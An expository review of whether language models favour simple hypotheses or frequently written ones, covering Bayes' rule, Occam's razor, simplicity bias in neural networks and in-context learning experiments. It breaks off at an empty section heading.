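# Do language models prefer simple explanations or frequently written ones?

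## Simplicity and frequency as reasons to prefer a hypothesis

A language model learns from a very large body of text and then answers questions, writes code or reasons about evidence in words. The evidence often fits more than one hypothesis, so something else has to decide which one the model favours. That could be simplicity, as many scientists have thought it should be, or frequency, meaning how often each hypothesis appears in the text the model learned from. The two often agree but sometimes clash, as they do in explanations of the lift on an aeroplane wing.

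In one common but wrong explanation of lift, the top of a wing is longer than the bottom, so air going over the top must move faster to rejoin the air below at the back edge, and because faster air has lower pressure, the wing is lifted. Textbooks and pilots' manuals repeat this explanation, and NASA's teaching page *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* lists it among the most widely circulated wrong ones. When the engineer Holger Babinsky describes it to an audience and asks who has heard it, 95% raise their hands, according to the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*.

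The better explanation is that the wing's shape bends the airflow, and bent airflow has lower pressure above the wing and higher pressure below. This explanation is also simpler if one counts assumptions, because it doesn't require the two streams to meet at the back edge. That assumption has no physical basis, and in Babinsky's film of smoke pulses the upper air gets there first. The better explanation also needs nothing extra to cover flat-winged paper aeroplanes and stunt planes flying upside down.

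To test whether a language model prefers simple hypotheses or frequently written ones, we need hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and we need to vary either simplicity or frequency while holding the other constant. The wing example meets neither condition. Measurements rule out the popular account, and a model that gives the right explanation may have favoured the account with fewer assumptions or may have read enough corrections by aerodynamicists.

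### How training could produce both preferences

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that came next gets a little more probability. Over trillions of tokens, this rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation appears in the text. If nine in ten passages that begin "wings lift because" go on to the longer path, the best-scoring forecast gives the longer path a probability of nine-tenths. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) illustrates the general point with a coin. "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" report the same event, but the probability a model gives to each wording reflects how often people use it, not how coins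 fall.

It is less obvious why a model might prefer simple hypotheses. A model has limited capacity, and learning one rule that covers a thousand sentences uses less of it than memorizing each sentence. Training may also reach simple functions more readily than complicated ones. Statisticians use the term "inductive bias" for a learner's tendency to pick some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

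In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward answers that human raters or automatic checkers approve. Rewards for correct answers can make a model less likely to favor whatever its training text repeats most. Rewards for answers that raters like might have the opposite effect, since the raters grew up reading much the same text.

In-context learning, by contrast, doesn't change the model's weights. A user puts examples in the prompt, say ten pairs of numbers, and the model infers the rule that links them. This is useful to experimenters because they can make up a rule that nobody has written down.

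### Measuring simplicity and frequency

"Simpler" means little until someone says how to measure it, and three measures do most of the work in this field.

The most intuitive measure of simplicity is the number of causes in an explanation. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) distinguishes counting all the causes from counting only the unexplained ones. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight. If insomnia and a poor appetite arose separately, there are two causes, both unexplained. If depression brought on both the insomnia and the poor appetite, there are three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. In experiments with invented diseases, people's preferences tracked the number of unexplained causes, not the total.

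Another measure is the number of free parameters, the adjustable quantities that a hypothesis leaves open until the data fix them. A straight line has two and a parabola three. More parameters usually let a hypothesis fit more patterns, but the count is only a rough guide. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, mention a formula with a single parameter that can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. They also describe fitting polynomials to noisy data from a cubic equation. A polynomial of degree three predicts new points well and one of degree twenty predicts them badly, but one of degree one thousand predicts them well again. The fitting procedure seems to favour smooth curves even when the number of parameters allows rougher ones.

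Description length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis, or to state the hypothesis together with whatever data it leaves unexplained. Its purest form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language used.

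These measures can disagree. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, which has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. Sober (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Ockham's Razor*, describes a dispute over whether chimpanzees know what others can see, in which both sides appeal to simplicity. Sceptics say their view is simpler because it credits chimpanzees only with tracking behaviour. Their opponents answer that a single capacity for reading minds explains all the experiments, while the sceptics need a new behavioural rule for each.

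Textual frequency is how often a hypothesis, or the wording that expresses it, occurs in the training text, whereas the base rate is how often the thing itself occurs in the world. People rarely write that someone breathed, because readers assume it. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses this example to explain reporting bias, the gap between what is common in text and what is likely in the world, which Gordon and Van Durme described in 2013. Similarly, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "yellow banana" is a less likely pair of words than "green banana". In Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, heart disease and cancer account for 56% of the American deaths compared but 7% of the news coverage, while homicide's share of *New York Times* coverage was 43 times its share of deaths.

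A doctor is right to use base rates and suspect common diseases first. If a language model instead favors the diseases described most often, its base rates are distorted, because how often a disease is written about can differ from how often it occurs.

### Where each enters Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a preference of either kind should count against evidence. For two hypotheses H1 and H2 and data D, one can write it as a sum:

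log [P(H1 | D) / P(H2 | D)] = log [P(H1) / P(H2)] + log [P(D | H1) / P(D | H2)]

The left side is the log posterior odds: how far H1 is ahead of H2 once the data are in. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, how far ahead it was beforehand. The last is the log likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis made the data. (Applied to a language model, all this concerns the probabilities it states or assigns, whatever does or doesn't go on inside it.)

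Textual frequency enters through the prior. A model whose training text contains H1 nine times as often as H2 may start with odds of nine to one in favor of H1. However, frequency can also be evidence when it comes from independent reports rather than copies of one report.

Simplicity can favor a hypothesis in two ways, one of which is also through the prior probability. Sober recounts that the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 to give simpler equations higher prior probabilities. In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) likewise treat simplicity as a term in the prior, separate from how well an explanation predicts the facts.

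Bayes' rule can also favor simpler hypotheses because of how it treats the data, even if the prior doesn't favor them. A hypothesis with free parameters gives the data a different probability for each setting of those parameters. Bayes' rule uses the average of these probabilities, called the marginal likelihood, with each setting weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols, 2018) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads four times in ten. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives this result a probability of 0.21. A rival hypothesis allows the chance of heads to be 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, all equally likely. Its best setting, 40%, gives the result a probability of 0.25, but most of its other settings give much lower probabilities, and the average is 0.11. If the two hypotheses were equally probable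 beforehand, the fair coin is now nearly twice as probable as its rival, because the flexible hypothesis spread more of its probability over results that didn't occur. The same averaging penalizes longer memory when the rivals are Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the last few.

The preferences for simple hypotheses and for frequently written ones can conflict. Suppose writers state hypothesis A nine times as often as hypothesis B, and a model takes those proportions as its prior. A spreads its predictions evenly over 100 possible outcomes, B over only 5, and the outcome that occurs is one that both allow. A gave it a probability of 1/100 and B gave it 1/5, so the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1 for B. Combined with the prior odds of 9 to 1 for A, this gives odds of 20 to 9 for B, a probability of about 69%. In bits, the prior favored A by 3.2 and the data favored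 B by 4.3. If A had allowed only 45 outcomes, the two hypotheses would have been equally probable, and if it had allowed fewer, the model would have been right to prefer A.

Some preference for hypotheses that appear often in text is reasonable, at least where frequency in text is a fair estimate of the base rate. The preference becomes a fault when a model keeps it despite evidence that should have overturned it.

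### Short codes and simple predictors

Frequency and simplicity are harder to separate than the worked example suggests. A basic result in coding theory is that the shortest way to encode a stream of messages gives short codes to the common ones. The ideal length of a code, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the message's probability. If A makes up nine-tenths of the messages and B one-tenth, A should get about 0.15 bits and B about 3.3. The difference of 3.2 bits equals A's lead in the prior above.

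Measuring description length with a code fitted to the training text makes the frequent hypothesis the simple one by definition, so no experiment could separate a preference for simplicity from a preference for frequency. Telling them apart requires another measure of simplicity, such as the number of causes a hypothesis involves or the length of a program that expresses it in a language chosen without regard to the training text.

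Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, and a simple predictor of text need not contain a simple theory of the world.

(Correction to the sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "There is a second trap. Pretraining rewards good prediction of text, and a simple predictor of text need not contain a simple theory of the world.")

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 passages on lift attribute it to the longer path over the wing, and 100 to the wing bending the airflow. A predictor that stores those proportions needs about 470 bits to encode which account each passage gives. A predictor that contains correct aerodynamics and assigns 99% probability to the correct account needs about 6,000, because each passage giving the popular account takes 6.6 bits to encode. It could match the first predictor by adding a record of what people wrongly believe, but it would then have to store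 both the aerodynamics and the record, so repeating the popular theory is the simplest policy on these passages.

The balance shifts if the text also contains wind-tunnel readings and worked engineering problems, because correct aerodynamics would help predict those. How far it shifts is an empirical question. But a finding that networks favour simple functions doesn't by itself show that they favour simple theories, and may even help explain why they repeat popular ones.

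### How people trade simplicity against probability

Human judgements can serve as a baseline for comparison with language models. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. Simplicity here is the number of causes. Because the diseases are invented, the students could not have read more about one answer than another. With no further information, 96% chose the single disease.

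That could be sound reasoning about probability, since having two diseases together is rarer than having one if all three are equally common. So Lombrozo told 144 new participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, varying the numbers between groups of 18. In a further experiment, 108 people saw individual aliens on a screen instead of totals.

| Odds, one disease to two | Probability of one disease from the base rates | Chose one disease (totals on paper) | Chose one disease (cases on screen) |
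|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 61% | not tested |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

People did respond to the base rates, but they started out favouring a single cause. Lombrozo's statistical fit to the paper version puts this initial preference at about four to one, a prior of 79%, and suggests that people gave the base rates roughly their proper weight. The estimate treats the share of a group that chose an answer as a probability, and the groups were small, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. For the on-screen version, the estimated prior was 68%.

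Among people who saw the 1:2 odds in the screen version, those who chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose two diseases estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Preferring the simple explanation had apparently led people to remember its cause as more common than it was.

The preference largely disappeared when people didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves. At odds of 2:3, Lombrozo told one group how many aliens had both of the other diseases, and only 17% still chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had no such clear effect, with 46% choosing the single disease.

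Blanchard and colleagues tested the other kind of simplicity, narrow predictions. Their participants had to decide which of two equally common frog-like species a spotted family belonged to. As the researchers widened the range of spot counts possible for one species, from exactly two to anywhere between 1 and 100, participants became less likely to choose it, as they should when judging by marginal likelihood. Only 6% of their written reasons mentioned anything like flexibility. Yet *Humans neglect complexity in predictive model selection* reports that people who were shown data and asked to choose between predictive models of it often picked ones that fitted the noise. So people don't have one fixed level of preference for simplicity that a language model could match.

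### Whether simpler hypotheses are likelier to be true

The advice to prefer simple hypotheses is called Occam's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Isaac Newton, as Sober recounts, justified his own version by appealing to God's creation of the laws of nature, but modern defenders need a different justification.

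One form of the razor follows from probability theory. "A is true" can't be less probable than "A and B are both true", so a person who doesn't need B may as well stay silent about it. Sober distinguishes this razor of silence from a razor of denial, which favours "A and not B" over "A and B". Probability theory offers no general support for the razor of denial. It also doesn't settle Lombrozo's diagnoses, because the two-disease answer isn't the one-disease answer with something added.

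Karl Popper objected to Wrinch and Jeffreys that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, a circle is a special kind of ellipse, so "the orbit is a circle" can never be more probable than "the orbit is an ellipse". One reply is to compare circles only with ellipses that aren't circles. It is then consistent to give circles a higher prior, but consistency alone is no reason to do so.

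Other defences of simplicity appeal to prediction rather than truth. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit and its number of adjustable parameters. Learning theory offers a related argument. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing 100 independent tests. If a researcher began with 1,000 candidate rules, the chance that any rule this bad would pass is under 3%. With a million candidates, dozens of bad rules could pass, so passing the tests proves little. This is a reason to prefer a short list of candidates, whether or not the world is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who defends the razor on such grounds, but describes the razor's broader relevance to decisions as obscure.

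Shalizi writes in the notebook entry *Occam's Razor* (2016) that experience flatly contradicts the hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Shalizi prefers Kevin Kelly's proposal that the razor guides inquiry, because someone who always holds the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reaches the truth more directly. But Shalizi is not yet satisfied with the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" in the proofs.

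Astronomers still debate why galaxies rotate as if they held far more matter than anyone can see. Either they contain unseen dark matter, or gravity departs from Newton's law at very low accelerations, as a proposal called MOND holds. According to *ΛCDM and MOND compared*, which argues for MOND, fitting a galaxy's rotation takes three parameters with dark matter and one with MOND. Dark matter has nonetheless drawn far more attention. Antoniou (2025), in *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?*, argues that this happened for good reasons, because dark matter solved more problems, fitted more easily with established physics and allowed independent tests. Khelashvili, Rudakovskyi and Hossenfelder (2024), in *SPARC galaxies prefer Dark Matter over MOND*, compared the two by Bayesian methods and found that the rotation curves favoured dark matter overall despite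 its extra parameters, although galaxies with imprecise data typically favoured MOND. A language model that sides with dark matter might be repeating the majority view or following the majority's reasons, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

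## Neural networks choosing among functions that fit the same data

Researchers can look for a preference for simplicity in small networks that have not been trained on text. Many of these experiments use Boolean functions, which take a string of zeros and ones and return a single zero or one. There are 128 different strings of seven bits, and a function assigns zero or one to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. One of them returns zero for every string and another copies the first bit, but nearly all the others have no pattern that anyone could summarise.

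Suppose a network learns the right answers for 64 of the 128 strings. About 18 billion billion functions (2^64) fit those answers perfectly but disagree about the other 64 strings, so the network's predictions for those strings depend on its inductive bias.

### Drawing weights at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias without training the network. They built a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output. They set its weights at random, ran all 128 input strings through it and recorded which function it computed. They repeated this with new random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

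Some functions came up repeatedly in the experiment's ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all the functions were equally likely. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(89r), which would give the most common one about 1% of all draws. If this curve is extended to all 2^128 functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can confirm only the top part of the curve.

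To measure each function's complexity, the researchers wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel-Ziv compression method, which splits the string into a dictionary of patterns. A function counts as simpler if its string needs fewer patterns. This measure is a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Every function with a high probability had low complexity on this measure, and the probabilities also tracked other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression.

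### Why complex functions can't be common

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a bound that Kamaludin Dingle had derived with two of them for a wide class of processes that turn inputs into outputs. Here the inputs are the weights and the output is the function that the network computes:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K̃(f) is the estimated complexity of f in bits. The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but are the same for every function. If a is 1, each additional ten bits of complexity lower the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of about 1,000.

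The reason is the link between probability and code length from the previous section. Anyone who knows the network's layout could in principle work out which functions random weights produce most often, and give those functions the shortest codes. A function with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would get a code of about ten bits, so its shortest description can't be much longer than ten bits plus a description of the layout. A function with no short description therefore can't be common.

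The argument works only if the network's layout is easy to describe and there are many more settings of the weights than functions. It gives only an upper limit on how common a function can be, so a simple function can still be rare. The limit also doesn't prove that a network favours some functions over others, which is why the counting was necessary.

To test whether training overrides the effect of random weights, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often training produced a particular function with how often that function would appear among random weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. However, they used two variants of the most basic training method because the method itself couldn't fit all the examples in this task.

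### Changing the strength of the preference

A network might favour simple functions yet predict well for some other reason. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the preference and kept the task the same. They used a type of network in which the preference depends on the spread (standard deviation) of the random starting weights. The network strongly favours simple functions at a spread of 1, but its outputs become erratic and the preference weakens at 8.

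They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 strings, from 1,000 random starts each, until the network made no errors on those strings. When the target function was simple, the narrow version made far fewer errors on the other 64 strings. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the wide version usually learned one that was too complex. Both did badly on very complex functions. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training strings did no better than chance.

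Even the wide version had a large preference for simplicity, with the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is close to what the researchers found in the narrow version. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K) for a complexity of K bits, functions that are 100 bits more complex are together about a million times as likely. So a preference for simplicity has to be very steep to have much effect on what a network learns.

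This set-up also separates the parts of Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability that random weights produce a function. The likelihood is 1 if the function matches every training example and 0 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio between any two functions that fit is 1, and their relative posterior probability depends only on the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all strings matches m training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues combined this probability with the prior for each level of complexity to predict how complex the trained network's function would be. The predictions captured the main pattern for both versions of the network and for three different target functions.

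The researchers found similar behaviour in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. More widely spread starting weights made those networks worse at classifying new images. The disadvantage shrank when the researchers scrambled a quarter or half of the digit labels, which made the right answers more complex. This evidence is weaker because they couldn't calculate the likelihoods for systems this large. They also suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases that training adds.

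### Small weights and short programs

Random draws are one way to connect networks with simplicity, and the size of the weights is another. Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and this tends to improve predictions on new data. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers an explanation by proving that small weights go with short programs:

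minimum of ‖θ‖^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here θ is the list of the network's weights, and ‖θ‖^p is the sum of their sizes, each raised to a power p. δ is the smallest size a non-zero weight can have. The minimum is over all networks that compute the function f, and K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The symbol ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The theorem applies to transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that run the same block of layers repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed precision.

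The proof works in both directions. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, so a network with a small total has few non-zero weights. A program can reproduce such a network by listing the positions of those weights, which takes about log₂ n bits for each of n weights. Conversely, Musat shows how to store any program in the positions of a network's weights with almost no waste. If the formula held exactly for a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, that function would need about 50,000 weights of the smallest size.

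The theorem is about the smallest network that computes a function, which training may not find. The theorem also doesn't explain the results from random draws, because those depend on how many settings of the weights give each function. Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that common ways of drawing random weights don't reproduce the full preference for short programs.

### When more data overturns a simple rule

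A simple function that fits the training data can still be the wrong one. Suppose a network learns to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. Most water birds in the training photographs are on water, so the network can score well by using the background, but it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn. Researchers call a feature like the background a shortcut.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. In their account, the network behaves as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost:

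total cost = bits to state the rule + N × extra bits per example

N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits are those added to the encoding of each label because the rule predicts imperfectly. Stating the rule takes the same number of bits however much data there is, so the rule's length matters less as the data grow.

Suppose, for example, that the background rule takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.3 bits per photograph, while a rule about the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The background rule has the lower total up to 4,500 photographs, and the shape rule has the lower total after that. Now add a third rule, which recognises the places where the photographs were taken and uses them to improve its guesses. It takes 10,000 bits and wastes nothing, so it has the lowest total after 90,000 photographs, but it will fail in new places. The network would use the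 bird's shape only between 4,500 and 90,000 photographs, so more data would help at first and then do harm.

To test the theory, the researchers made images of handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low and high numbers. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A pattern of pixels at the edge of the image was more reliable, but using it meant memorising many patterns. With more data, the networks switched clues in the order the theory predicted. However, description length here depends on the learner, because its built-in knowledge makes some rules shorter to state. A rule may count as simple partly because this kind of network learns it easily, which makes the agreement with the theory less surprising.

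*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts that preferring simple solutions is generally sensible, but argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut. Vision took millions of years to evolve, so a trivial rule that seems to recognise objects most likely relies on some accident of the training images. The proposed remedy starts by training a deliberately small network. If that network succeeds, it suggests that the data contain a shortcut.

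### What counts as simple depends on the network

The parity function returns 1 if a string contains an odd number of ones. A very short program can compute it for a string of any length, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But it has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any one bit changes the answer. Sensitivity is the number of bits that would change a function's output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs.

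*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The LSTMs easily learned the parity of 40 bits, while the transformers struggled. When only four of the 40 bits counted, the transformers learned the rule, but the LSTMs memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. So the transformers did better on the rule with lower sensitivity, even though it needs a slightly longer program to specify which four bits count.

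Smaller design choices also matter. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) reports that a forecasting model that read its data in blocks of 16 measurements missed rapid oscillations that a version reading one measurement at a time could follow.

### Noisy inputs and long parities

A preference for low sensitivity should help a network ignore errors in its data, but it could also make the network ignore real detail. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Trapped by simplicity*. They computed the correct label for each string, flipped each input bit with a fixed probability, and trained networks on the damaged strings with the original labels. They then tested whether the networks labeled undamaged strings correctly.

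The transformers did very well on some functions. With 2,000 training examples and modest levels of noise, the median transformer was better than the best of 300 LSTMs at reporting the majority value of five bits hidden among 20 or 40. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 from noisy strings more often than LSTMs did. But parity and majority (of an odd number of bits) are unusual because the original function is also the best rule for predicting the label from a noisy string.

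For most functions, the best rule for predicting labels from damaged strings, in which some bits have been flipped, is not the original function. For example, if a function returns 1 for most strings and there is enough noise, the best guess is always 1. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random functions of ten-bit strings, each depending on only five, six or seven of the bits. They gave transformers 5,000 examples of each function, with up to 30% of the bits flipped. The transformers predicted the labels of damaged strings almost as well as possible, but they recovered the original function only when it was close to the best rule for damaged strings. This doesn't show that a preference for simplicity caused the failures, because a network trained to predict labels from damaged strings should learn the best rule for doing so.

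The researchers therefore looked for a function for which the two rules would be almost equally accurate. They chose one that returns 1 when exactly three or four of eight bits are ones, and flipped 20% of the bits. The definition implies that the best rule for damaged strings returns 1 for two, three or four ones. This rule is right 62.4% of the time and has a sensitivity of 2.6, compared with 62.0% and 3.5 for the original function. In 5,000 examples, the two rules would give different answers about 550 times, and the less sensitive rule would be right on only about 20 more of those, which is within the range of chance.

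The transformers settled near the less sensitive rule. When the researchers added a training penalty for low sensitivity, the transformers learned the original function, but only for a narrow range of penalties. The LSTMs also failed to learn the original function without the penalty, but because they memorised the training examples. This experiment is better evidence that the transformers' own bias determined the outcome, though it used only one carefully selected function, and the less sensitive rule was slightly more accurate.

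In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared a small transformer with a plain network that has no attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates different positions in the input. The networks had to learn parity, which here meant whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The transformer handled noise better, while the plain network did better on long strings. Both could learn the rule for 16 bits from 8,000 examples, which covered at most an eighth of the possible strings, so both favoured parity over memorisation.

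At 18 bits without noise, the transformer's results depended on the amount of data in an unexpected way. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training examples | Accuracy on training data, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new data, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new data, steps in proportion to examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
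| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% |

With a fixed number of training steps, the transformer did better on new data when trained on 8,000 examples than on 2,400. Adding examples beyond 8,000 made it worse, because it could no longer fit even its training examples. With enough steps, it learned the rule perfectly. So at least some of the apparent bias against complex functions is due to slow learning.

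Paren also set a reliable but complex clue against five simple, unreliable ones. Each simple clue was a short parity that gave the right label 60% of the time, and the complex clue was a longer parity that was always right. A majority vote of the five simple clues would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the reliable clue when it was ten or more bits long, unless the simple clues were only two bits each. When the networks received new examples at every step, the plain network improved and the transformer often got worse. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its architecture.

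The training data in these experiments contain no text, so none of the Boolean functions is stated more often than another. The results therefore can't show what a network would do if a complex hypothesis appeared a thousand times in its training text and a simple one appeared once. A preference for simple functions could lead a language model to produce the simple hypothesis. It could also lead the model to repeat the popular one, because a simple function for predicting text need not contain a simple theory of the world.

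## Transformers choosing between a simple and a complex rule in a prompt

In the previous section, training changed each network's weights to fit one function at a time. With in-context learning, the weights stay fixed, and the examples in the prompt may fit both a simple rule and a complex one. Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch decide how often each kind of rule appears in its training data, so they can vary frequency and simplicity separately.

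Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, did this with Markov chains of three symbols, say A, B and C. In an order-1 chain, the next symbol depends only on the one before it, so a table with three rows describes the whole chain. The row for A might give A a probability of 20%, B 70% and C 10%. In an order-3 chain, the next symbol depends on the three before it, so the table needs 27 rows, one for each triple from AAA to CCC.

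Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain. Its order-3 table repeats the order-1 row for A in all nine rows whose triples end in A, and does the same for B and C. Both tables produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, so no sequence from an order-1 chain can rule out an order-3 description. Simplicity here means having fewer free parameters. Each row has two, because its three probabilities must add up to 1, so the order-1 table has six and the order-3 table has 54.

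For each training sequence, the researchers picked one of the two orders with equal probability, filled in a new table at random and generated 300 symbols from it. The transformer learned to predict each next symbol. Because every table was new, it couldn't succeed by memorising them. The researchers then tested it on sequences from unseen tables and compared its predictions with how often each symbol had followed the current symbol in the prompt, and with how often each had followed the last three symbols.

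The transformer's predictions were closest to the counts based on one preceding symbol for order-1 sequences and on three for order-3 sequences. A transformer trained on orders 1 and 2 adapted in the same way. A version trained on sequences of 400 symbols made predictions for order-1 sequences that stayed close to the simpler counts even for short prompts, where the two sets of counts differ most.

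A test with linear regression gave the same result. Each example consisted of 20 numbers and a label. The label was a weighted sum of all 20 numbers in complex tasks and of only the first ten in simple tasks. Given 15 examples of a simple task, many sets of 20 weights reproduce every label, and so does one set of ten. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the ten-weight solution.

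Ten examples are enough to determine the simple rule's ten weights, so the rule predicts the eleventh label exactly. If the labels depended on all 20 numbers, the eleventh could be almost anything and would be very unlikely to match that prediction. A match therefore makes the simple rule the more likely explanation.

### Why a longer memory counts against a rule

The Markov chains are less clear-cut because both orders allow every sequence. Deora and colleagues explain the transformer's choice by the marginal likelihood, the average described earlier that penalises flexible hypotheses. For a long sequence, a standard approximation is:

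log p(X | s) ≈ log p̂(X | s) − [V^s(V − 1)/2] log T

X is the sequence, T its length, s the order and V the number of possible symbols. The first term on the right is the log probability of the sequence under the best-fitting table of order s. The second is a penalty of ½ log T per free parameter. The penalty arises because T symbols determine a parameter only to within roughly 1/√T, so about that fraction of its possible settings fit the data well, and the average also includes all the settings that fit poorly.

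With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty is 3 × 5.7, or 17 nats, for order 1 and 27 × 5.7, or 154 nats, for order 3, a difference of about 137 nats. The larger table reduces this gap a little by fitting chance patterns in the sequence. Each unnecessary parameter improves the fit by about half a nat on average, so the 48 extra parameters reduce the gap by about 24 nats, which leaves the simple rule ahead by 113.

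This figure is too high because the approximation assumes plenty of data for every row, and 300 symbols spread over 27 rows is only about 11 per row. Computing the average marginal likelihoods without the approximation gives the simple rule a lead nearer 25 nats, which is still odds of tens of billions to one.

For order-3 sequences of this length, the approximation can pick the wrong rule. Remembering three symbols instead of one improves predictions by at most 0.27 nats per symbol on average, or 80 nats over the whole sequence. Overfitting adds another 24, for a total of 104, which is less than the penalty of 137. The transformer still used all three symbols, as an exact Bayesian calculation would for a typical sequence. The approximation also gives the right answer for much longer sequences, because the improvement grows in proportion to the sequence length T, while the penalty grows only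 with the logarithm of T.

### Paying for complexity with bad predictions

The penalty is easier to understand if we imagine a learner predicting the sequence one symbol at a time. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities a Bayesian learner would give each symbol, knowing only the symbols before it. A learner with 27 rows starts out knowing nothing about any of them, and it makes some poor predictions in each row before the counts build up. The rows are independent, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) notes that observing one context reveals nothing about the rest, so the learner can't use one row to fill in another. A learner with three rows gets past these early poor predictions much sooner.

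*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) applies this idea to in-context learning generally. It uses a compression method called prequential coding, in which a sender transmits data one item at a time. A learner trained on the items so far assigns probabilities to the next one, and the better its prediction, the fewer bits the item takes. Training a language model on next-token prediction minimises the same total number of bits. The training therefore rewards ways of learning that reach good predictions after few examples, which is easier when the rule they learn is simple.

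Prequential coding also gives an estimate of the learned rule's description length. By the end, the receiver has the data and can reconstruct the final model, so the total number of bits sent covers both. Marty and colleagues subtract the bits needed to encode the data under the final model, and the remainder is their estimate of the model's description length.

To check that the training objective matters, Elmoznino and colleagues trained a second set of transformers, with the same architecture, to predict labels that had already appeared in the prompt instead of new ones. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, these transformers fitted wiggly curves that followed the noise, while the ones trained to predict new labels fitted simpler curves closer to the true function. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the prompt contained many examples, as expected if simplicity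 matters most when data are scarce.

### How much frequency counts

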